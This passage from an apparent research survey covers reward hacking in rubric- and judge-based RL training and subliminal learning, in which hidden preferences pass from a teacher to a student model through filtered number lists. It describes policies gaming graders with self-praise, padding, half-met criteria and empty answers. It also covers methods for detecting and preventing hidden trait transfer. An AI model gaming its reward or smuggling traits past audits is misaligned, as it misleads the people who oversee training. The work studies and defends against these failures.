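Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the onset without knowing about the bonus. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the policy might be exploiting, and wrote code to count that feature over time. It then narrowed down the step at which the count began to rise sharply.

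The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 120 steps in total. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, but hacking emerged so gradually there that the estimate still fell within the researchers' own range. General-purpose coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a self-satisfied sentence looks harmless unless one notices how widespread it has become.

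These results are encouraging for outside oversight because the agent needed only records that a developer could hand over, not the policy or the judge. But each run had only one planted bias, and real judges have many. The comparison also doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all six runs contained hacking.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy can rely on a trick if the same criteria reward it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt within a step with the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another.

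The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade answers to questions outside the training set. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy trained without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with preference models. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

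The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter policies over steps 400 to 600. "Undeserved" is the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria removed | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: undeserved | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
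| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout helped most in science, where it slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science policy with half its criteria removed still lost 16.4 points after its peak. The policy without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training there would have worked better than training to the end with dropout. Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

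Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which makes removing criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a unit raises this to 50%. Yang and colleagues call this method Block Dropout and report that it added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score.

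Differences this small need repeated runs, but nearly every result comes from a single run. Only the medical policy with 4 billion parameters was run twice, and it scored 26.2% and then 23.1% with ordinary dropout, and 25.1% and then 25.9% with Block Dropout. The reported gain of 2.8 points compares the later runs, while the earlier runs show a loss of 1.1 points. The medical gains in the table are all smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the two ordinary dropout runs, so only the science result looks reliable.

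With dropout, each update uses only some of the rubric's criteria. The program picks them from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so an auditor with those two values and the code can still work out which criteria counted.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for loopholes before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which language models attack and repair a rubric in turn. The attacker writes a bad answer that gets full marks. A separate judge, working without the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then rewrites the criteria, and the new version is kept only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still there. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change.

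In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. The attacker's answer gives Paris but places it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible loopholes without writing out the bad answer. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

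The researchers then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 real requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. A rival method won the other two, both for Qwen2.5-7B, but RubricArmor moved ahead once the benchmarks corrected for length or style, which suggests that its rubrics encouraged less padding. This evidence about hacking is indirect, because the researchers did not track undeserved credit during training.

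An auditor could use the same procedure, without the repair step, to count how many of a developer's rubrics give full marks to a confirmed bad answer. This would take only the rubrics, the judge and some computing time. The count would depend on the model that confirms the defects, and that model's mistakes can also end up in repaired rubrics.

### Comparing the rewards

Each kind of reward has its own weak points, including the keyword padding and the empty answers that earlier experiments turned up:

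| Reward | What policies exploited | What an auditor could find beforehand | What reveals it during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Errors on answers unlike the training pairs | Biases that someone thinks to test for | A better scorer, or people |
| Word overlap or keywords | Padding with keywords | The loophole, by calculation from the formula | Length and repetition |
| Probability of the reference | Higher scores for shorter reasoning | Little, from the references alone | Length of the reasoning |
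| Judge with a reference | Empty openings that the judge accepts | The flaw, by submitting blank answers | A collapse in answer length |
| Rubric | Half-met criteria, self-praise, and adding more content | Compound criteria and missing penalties, by reading; the judge's leniency, by testing | A second judge's verdict on each criterion |

The studies of rubrics could be so specific because both judges answered the same yes-or-no questions, as the last row shows, so the researchers could count disagreements and see which judge was more generous. At step 600 of the science run without dropout, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 89.5% of criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 46.0%. Almost all the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini being too generous. It failed only 0.1% of criteria that Claude passed. Two preference models, by contrast, give scores on different scales. An auditor can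 compare how they rank answers, but can't tell from the scores which misjudgment raised an answer's score.

Being able to count a reward's errors doesn't mean it has fewer of them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It traces overoptimization to errors in scoring the very best answers, the range a policy reaches after enough training, and reports that rubrics are an effective remedy. One reason is that rubrics can use good answers from other models as examples. Adding 5,000 such answers to a preference model's training data did not help it guide the policy, although other developers have succeeded with millions.

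That result favours rubrics, but the later studies found the same rise and fall with rubrics. No published experiment seems to have trained one policy on the same prompts with each kind of reward and measured hacking the same way throughout. Such an experiment couldn't use the exploitation rate, which is undefined without criteria. People would instead have to compare answers from each stage of training without knowing which reward produced them.

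## Cases the references and criteria do not cover

Sometimes the written target gives no guidance. A prompt may have no reference, or it may have many good answers that look nothing like the reference. The policy may start to fail in a way no criterion covers, or it may learn to write something better than the reference. A preference model produces a score in all these cases, but the score doesn't show whether it is reliable.

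### Prompts without a reference

If nobody has written a reference or rubric for a prompt, these methods can't score the answers, so the prompt drops out of training. Developers also deliberately leave out prompts that are hard to grade. *Chasing the Tail* used a hand-picked set of general prompts that excluded creative writing, and it gives "Tell me a good bedtime story" as an example of an unsuitable prompt.

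In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. They had a language model grade candidate prompts from 1 to 5, partly on whether an answer would be easy to evaluate, and skip creative requests. They kept about 20% of the prompts from one source and 10% from another.

If the training prompts include no requests for bedtime stories, the policy's responses to such requests will depend on what it learned from other prompts. An auditor can easily find missing subjects by comparing the training prompts with a sample of real requests.

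A preference model can score the story, but the score doesn't show whether it is well founded or a guess. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give the example of a prompt asking for a brief, practical tip. The preference model gives 8.0 to a short, useful answer and 20.0 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. The mean score of the four answers in the group is 9.0, so GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

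Their remedy is a preference model that predicts a range for each score. They use held-out data to set how wide the ranges must be to contain the true score at a chosen rate, and they shrink the advantages of answers with wide ranges. This reduced reward hacking in their experiments. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives a common framework for such methods. The statistical guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones, but a policy's answers become less like them as it trains, so the ranges may be least dependable for the unfamiliar answers that most need them.

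*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Over 25,600 answers from a policy in training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The researchers could check this because the tasks had an answer key, which a bedtime story does not have.

### Prompts too open for precise criteria

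Rubrics can be written for open-ended prompts, but their criteria tend to be vague. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "explain machine learning", for which no list could cover every good answer. Judges also agree less about vague criteria, such as "gives an accurate explanation". Four judges had an average agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 of 0.61 (Cohen's kappa) on such criteria, compared with 0.72 on criteria that spell out what the answer should contain. The sample included only 59 vague criteria, but agreement was lower on them for all four judges.

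Zhang and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the prompts. One user asked how much testosterone is safe in men. A model told to narrow the question rewrote it to ask for the upper limit of the normal range in a particular 2018 guideline, and the criteria required that figure. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

In the full method, a model extracts key points from answers by several strong models, then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. For the testosterone question, it wrote a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a level of 1,450 ng/dL. Ten of the case's 13 criteria distinguished between the sampled answers.

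The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 rewritten prompts and compared it with other versions on a later edition of Arena-Hard:

| Training after SFT | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Preference model | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| Preference model with a length penalty | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics, original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics, rewritten prompts | 76.5 | 58.9 |

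Rubrics for the original prompts made the policy slightly worse, while rubrics for the rewritten prompts clearly improved it. The preference model did badly because answers grew past the benchmark's length limits. A length penalty fixed most of this, but not in creative writing.

However, rewriting a prompt makes the criteria precise by changing the question. The user wanted to know what level is safe, but the policy trained on a case about an athlete. An auditor who saw only the rewritten prompts would find few gaps, so the developer should also provide the original prompts.

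### Many good answers and one reference

Suppose someone does write a reference for the bedtime story, about a dragon who is afraid of the dark. A good story about a lighthouse keeper would get a low overlap score because it shares few words with the reference. A rubric drawn from the reference could also score it too low if it required the main character to overcome a fear. A preference model has the advantage of not comparing the story with any particular text, although its scores are only as good as the pairs it learned from.

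Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, studied this problem with video scripts. A model reconstructed scripts from real videos to serve as references, and another wrote five to seven requests for each script. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| SFT on the reference scripts | 44.0 |
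| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| Rubric for each request, revised to reward strengths | 74.0 |
| Rubric for each request, revised to penalize flaws | 75.8 |

SFT made the policy much worse. More than 80% of its scripts got no marks for covering the requested content. Tian and colleagues suspect overfitting, and using one script as the right answer to several different requests probably contributed. The rubrics avoided this problem because a model wrote them from the untrained policy's own attempts, without copying the reference's plot.

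The revised rubrics change during training. Once every answer in a group gets full marks on a criterion, a language model may compare the current answers and replace that criterion with one for a difference the rest of the rubric misses. Criteria that still separate answers stay in place. The judge then rescores the same answers.

Penalizing flaws suits prompts with many good answers. The criterion "no character acts without a reason" penalizes a bad story whether it is about the dragon or the lighthouse keeper. Penalties lowered scores in Li and colleagues' medical experiments, but those rubrics were fixed, whereas these criteria describe flaws in answers the policy has just written. GPT-5.4 revised the rubrics and graded the final scripts, so some of the gain may only reflect what GPT-5.4 tends to score highly. This is less of a concern because people who compared the scripts blind also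 preferred the new ones.

### Failures that appear during training

Rubrics mostly list what a good answer should contain, so a new kind of bad answer can still earn full marks. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, try to catch such failures as they arise. At each training step, the current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model, either the original policy or the version from the previous step, writes eight more. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric misses into new criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight remain. The judge adds these to the human-written criteria for that update only.

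The researchers support this with a mathematical bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and that the rubric lists only some of them. If $g_U$ is the ideal update and $g_R$ is the update based on the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2}\;\sum_{j\,\text{missing}} |w_j|$$

where the sum adds up the weights of the missing criteria. If these weights total 6, adding a missing criterion worth 3 halves the largest possible error.

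The new criterion has to be correct, though. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. The researchers suggest that a new criterion could reward adding "This reaction is specific to CO2". But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so that criterion would reward a mistake.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts:

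| Criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus fixed general rules | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus comparisons with the original policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

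Comparing answers worked better than looking at them one at a time. But the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval in the last row shrinks to 2.4 points after correction for length, so longer answers account for much of it.

Shao and colleagues use a similar method but keep some of the new criteria. Before training, a model searches the web for each prompt and writes starting criteria, which stay throughout. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's eight answers and its search results, then writes up to five new criteria. The program later drops any new criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps at most five for each prompt, those with the widest spread of scores.

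To demonstrate the method, they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper about combining search with language models. The only starting criterion was that the paper should mention the first work on the subject. Some answers consisted of Python code, which this criterion did not rule out. GPT-4.1 added a criterion against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer. Problems were likely with such a weak starting rubric, so the results on ordinary tests are more informative. On those tests, changing the criteria raised the result by at most 2 points over the starting set.

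The rule for dropping criteria could let an old failure return. For example, once no answer contains code, the criterion against code no longer distinguishes between answers, so the program deletes it. If code reappears, it won't be penalized unless GPT-4.1 detects it again. Changing the criteria also does not guarantee improvement. When Tian and colleagues adapted this method to video scripts, it scored 70.4, below the 72.0 for fixed rubrics.

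A preference model might penalize irrelevant code in a survey paper even if nobody listed it as a fault, because people rarely choose such answers. It could also reward the code, in which case developers can retrain it on people's choices between the policy's latest answers. That correction is hidden in the model's weights, whereas anyone can read a written criterion against irrelevant code.

### Auditing criteria that change

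Someone who reads only the starting criteria in these experiments misses part of the training target. Rezaei and colleagues had people write 15,528 criteria for their 1,500 general prompts. Training went through the prompts three times, each time with about eight new temporary criteria per prompt. The temporary criteria totaled roughly 36,000, more than twice as many as people wrote.

The final *DR Tulu* run had 4,000 steps of 32 prompts each. GPT-4.1 could write up to five new criteria each time the run used a prompt, or up to 640,000 in total. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take almost 1,800 hours.

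Storing 640,000 sentences would take only a few hundred megabytes, but the log also has to record which criteria applied to which answers at which step. Without that record, an outsider can't recompute a reward or explain why two similar answers got different scores a week apart.

An auditor could check a random sample of about 400 criteria, which is enough to estimate the share with a given fault to within five percentage points. The sample would probably miss a fault that affects one criterion in 10,000, but such a fault would usually have little effect on the policy, because each criterion applies to only one prompt and often to only one update. Sensitive subjects such as suicide or elections are an exception, and an auditor should search for criteria on those subjects directly. The sample should also cover every stage of training, since a fault may appear only near the end.

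The instructions to the model that writes the criteria are short and can stay fixed, so they are worth reading closely. Reading them is less useful in some newer methods, which also train that model. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, retrain it when rewards no longer distinguish between answers, while *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains it alongside the policy at every step. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes the criteria for its own reasoning. People can still read the criteria, but the standards for choosing them are in a network's weights, as they are with a learned preference model.

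Developers can limit this burden by revising less. Tian and colleagues also tested periodically revising one shared rubric for each of three types of video, which produces few enough versions for a person to read them all. This scored 73.9, 1.1 points above the fixed shared rubrics and 1.9 below the best method. Developers can also finish all revisions before training, as *QUBRIC* and *Chasing the Tail* do. The starting set then applies to the whole run, but it can't be changed to address failures that appear later.

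### Answers better than the reference

Suppose the policy answers the medicine question with "The dose is 5 mg twice a day and never more than 10 mg", correctly adding a daily maximum that the reference leaves out. This answer has a BLEU score of 0.51, almost the same as the 0.50 for the answer with the tenfold overdose, while a copy of the reference scores 1. Rewards based on the probability of the reference also favour matching it over improving on it. A rubric drawn from the reference would give full marks to both the copy and the better answer, so training would not favour the addition. Li and colleagues use the term "supervision ceiling effect" for the limit that coarse criteria impose.

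A preference model does not limit a policy to the skill of whoever wrote the answers in its training pairs, because people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. But few exceptional answers appear in those pairs, so the model's scores for such answers are unreliable.

*Chasing the Tail* shows why errors on the best answers matter so much. It assumes that the true rewards of the original policy's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the scores used in training are too. If $t(s)$ is the true reward of an answer with score $s$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the average true reward after ideal training is

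$$\int_0^1 t(s)\,w(s)\,ds, \qquad w(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The factor $w(s)$ gives high-scoring answers far more influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error on answers that score 1 counts about 148 times as much as an equal error on answers that score 0.5. In the paper's calculations, a scorer that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon does almost as well as a perfect one.

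Rubrics are weakest at comparing answers from stronger models. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 itself preferred in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties count as wrong, and good answers often tie. In one example, two answers about a girl with a blood clot behind her eyes both scored 18 out of 20. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added a criterion for urgent imaging, which only one answer met. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%.

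The best rubrics used answers from 16 leading models. On medical prompts, the policy trained with them beat Qwen3-8B 34.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the first rubrics. The win rate was 26.8% with a preference model trained on pairs of the original policy's answers, and 22.4% with one trained on pairs from Gemini. These results favour rubrics as a way to learn from stronger models, but they don't show that a policy can surpass those models, since every policy still lost most of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B.

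*DR Tulu* has more direct evidence, because GPT-5 wrote most of the example reports for SFT using search tools that the researchers gave it. The four tests are SQAv2 (scientific literature), HealthBench, ResearchQA, and DeepResearchBench (general subjects):

| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the researchers' tools | 61.1 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 50.3 | 51.3 |
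| GPT-5 with its own search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |
| Policy after SFT | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| After 1,000 steps, criteria by GPT-4.1 | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| After 1,000 steps, criteria by Qwen3-8B | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| Final policy | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

(The paper gives the average after SFT as 53.9, but its four scores average 54.5.)

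The references came from GPT-5 with the same kind of tools as the final policy. The final policy did better than that set-up on three of the four tests, but only about as well overall as GPT-5's best set-up, which used its own search.

A web search can also give the writer of the criteria information it doesn't already have. In a shorter experiment, rubrics written after a web search led to an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written without one. About 56% of the search-based criteria stated specific facts, compared with 22% of the others.

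The run with Qwen3-8B tests whether the model that writes the criteria has to be stronger than the policy. Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both judged the answers and wrote the new criteria. The average score still rose by 3.9 points over SFT, but most of the gain came from SQAv2, which also grades citations. The average gain on the other three tests was only 0.8 points. The starting criteria also probably still came from GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model. The run is therefore weak evidence that a policy can improve much with criteria from a model no better than itself.

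## Biases and hidden traits passed on by the authors of references and by judges

Jiang and colleagues took all their references from GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4.1 wrote most of the changing criteria for *DR Tulu*. When one model writes most of a training target, its style, opinions, refusals and errors become the standard for every policy trained on that target. A careful reader can find many of these, but a model's preferences can also reach a policy through text that never mentions them, and even through scores.

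### Biases a reader could find

Suppose an overcautious model writes "I can't give medical advice, so please ask a pharmacist" as the reference for the medicine prompt. The correct answer, "Take 5 mg twice a day", would then have a BLEU score of 0, and training would favour refusals. An auditor can find such references by searching for common refusal phrases. Errors are harder to search for, and they are worse when one model writes all the references, because a model that is wrong about a drug will probably be wrong in every reference that mentions it.

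Student models inherit visible habits from a teacher's answers. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) describes a simple way to study this with public models, using traits such as the negative emotion that Google's Gemma 3 27B often expresses. In one experiment in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), student models that learned mathematics from solutions written in French got better at mathematics but also began answering in French.

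Anyone who opens the file will notice that the solutions are in French, but a political leaning is harder to spot because each reference may look reasonable on its own. An auditor could look for one by having a second model answer the same prompts and comparing its answers with the references. The tool that Movva and colleagues built for preference pairs could probably describe the differences, since it needs only two texts for each prompt.

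Filtering can fail even when the developer knows what to look for. In a set-up called phantom transfer, a teacher model told to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, answers ordinary instructions. A rule-based filter removes answers that refer to the target, and then a language model given the target removes any with even subtle signs of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that student models trained on the remaining answers still come to favour the target. The effect can pass between unrelated models, probably because the remaining answers still contain faint traces of the preference. People and language models can often identify these traces by reading the data, so a second, independent reading is worthwhile.

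### A preference carried by numbers

Some data seem to have no traces to read. Cloud and colleagues reported this in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026, according to the Live Science report by Hughes, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

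1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, learns from the remaining lists through SFT. It never sees the teacher's system prompt.
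5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

The student often outputs statements that it likes cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, but in Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals. They also found that code can carry a trait and that misaligned behaviour can spread this way.

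Numbers can carry a preference because the system prompt slightly changes how probable each number is. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that, in theory, the data identify the prompt. Let $L(s)$ be a model's expected loss on the teacher's lists when it has system prompt $s$. If $s^\ast$ is the teacher's prompt, then

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s^\ast)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

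The KL divergence is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. In the experiments, the loss averaged 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt. The teacher's cat prompt can be identified from a set of 10,000 lists, but not from any single list.

The shared base model matters because the same weights affect both number lists and answers about animals, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers also changes its answers about animals. As *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes, Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect number lists have no particular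 connection to the teacher's preference, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Other work traces subliminal learning to rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

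References for a real assistant would contain such positions too. A model that loves cats might be slightly more likely to write "twice a day" rather than "every twelve hours". Both are correct, so anyone checking the references for accuracy would have no reason to object.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is mostly a side effect of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues used for their open models. LoRA freezes a model's weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

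$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights without a rank limit, the effect disappeared.

They also found that this transfer depends on context. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. When tested with the same prompt, the student named a wolf in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before training. When tested with no system prompt, it named a wolf in 12.9%.

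In November, Feng and colleagues pointed out that the earlier study had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need much higher rates. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer no longer rose and then fell as rank increased, and it was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tested and with full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. High-rank students showed less transfer after 40 passes over 10,000 lists than after two passes over 25,800.

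This shows that the effect doesn't need LoRA, so the June paper was wrong on the main question. But Feng and colleagues mainly report each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their results are closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer would see. The finding about context still holds, so an auditor who tests a model without the system prompt used in training could miss the trait entirely.

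### Students often pick up a neighbouring trait

An auditor could also test for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 preferences in a category, such as colours or cities, and measured how much more likely the student became to name each of the 30. In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of naming "green" more than "emerald". The largest effects tended to be on options similar to the favourite, so testing for a group of related traits is safer than testing for one.

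A student may not share its teacher's attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher told to love cats and from one told to hate them. When asked what animal they loved, students of the first teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it. So a model prompted to avoid a subject could, in some cases, make its students favour it.

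### Looking for the trait in the data

Hu and colleagues turned their theory into a detection method called SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. It first trains a soft prompt, a series of 128 adjustable vectors that replace the system prompt's words, to predict the data. It then prompts the model to output its system prompt in readable sentences. SALVE builds the prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of the data.

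On number lists from teacher models that preferred one of four animals, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method did so in seven runs, and seven other methods never did. SALVE sometimes identified the trait even when ordinary training on the same data had no effect on a student model. In those cases, changing how the student was trained, for example by updating only its embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), could produce the effect. A developer who trains one student and sees nothing wrong therefore can't conclude that the data carry no hidden traits.

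SALVE is the most useful of these methods for auditing references because it works on the text before any policy has trained on it. Its main tests used planted preferences and the teacher's own model. An auditor would need the weights of the model that wrote the references, and should run SALVE on ordinary data to see what it returns when nothing is hidden.

Finding the individual tokens responsible for subliminal learning has proved harder. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests methods that estimate how much each piece of training data influences a model. Most of them correctly identified the most influential tokens. But training on the tokens they ranked lowest sometimes produced as much subliminal learning as training on a random selection, so deleting the top-ranked tokens may not prevent it.

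### Looking for the trait in the weights

Other methods examine the trained student. Amjith and colleagues determine which words the change in its weights makes more probable. This method identified the trait of nearly every student they trained.

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher on different tasks. It fine-tunes the same base model on each dataset and compares the weight changes. The method relies on the teacher's trait affecting every dataset in much the same way, while useful skills vary from task to task. It estimates the trait direction as proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets.

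For example, suppose three datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 4, 10 and 4 along a skill's. The averages are 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the average movement points mostly toward the skill. The variances are about 0.0067 and 8, and the movements along the two directions are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait. The researchers then exaggerate this direction in the model and read its answers to identify the trait. In tests on seven new tasks with animal preferences, removing the direction suppressed the trait with almost no loss of skill.

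STIFLE is attractive for auditing references by a single author because nobody has to guess the trait first. But it always returns some direction, and an auditor might find only a style that was already visible, such as the author's habit of writing long answers, since that would also be consistent across datasets.

### Preventing transfer during training

Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to stop the trait from forming. Their method, liminal training, adds a KL penalty toward the original model, at full strength during the first pass over the data and then fading to zero. They tested it on number lists and on correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, after removing any that mentioned the animal. The figures are averages over five models, in percentage points:

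| Change from the untrained model | Ordinary SFT | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the animal, after number lists | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of naming the animal, after mathematics solutions | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics accuracy | +23.0 | +22.2 |

The mathematics result is the closest to real references because its examples are correct solutions that a developer might well want to use. Liminal training reduced the unwanted preference with little loss of accuracy on average, although Llama 3 8B scored 7.3 points lower than with ordinary SFT. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

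These results seem to conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, who found that penalties made transfer stronger. In their experiments, a penalty on the size of the weight changes raised transfer in a rank-256 student to about the level of a rank-8 one. The results may differ because the penalties act on different things. Liminal training directly discourages the student from matching the teacher's choice of tokens. A penalty on weights still lets the student match them but favours a simple way of doing so, and adopting the teacher's preference may be the simplest. This can't fully explain the difference, because Feng and colleagues also saw more transfer when they strengthened the KL penalty in DPO. Until someone compares these methods under the same conditions, a developer should measure a penalty's effect before relying on it as protection.

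### Transfer through preference labels

In all these experiments, the student copies text that the teacher wrote. A policy trained with a judge writes its own answers, so the judge's preferences can reach it only through ratings of those answers, which are a much narrower channel.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested the case of preference pairs. A neutral Qwen2.5-7B student wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy of the same model acted as the judge. For each continuation $c$ to prompt $x$, the researchers compared how probable the judge found it with and without a system prompt about loving an animal:

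$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid x, \text{biased prompt}) - \log p(c \mid x, \text{neutral prompt})$$

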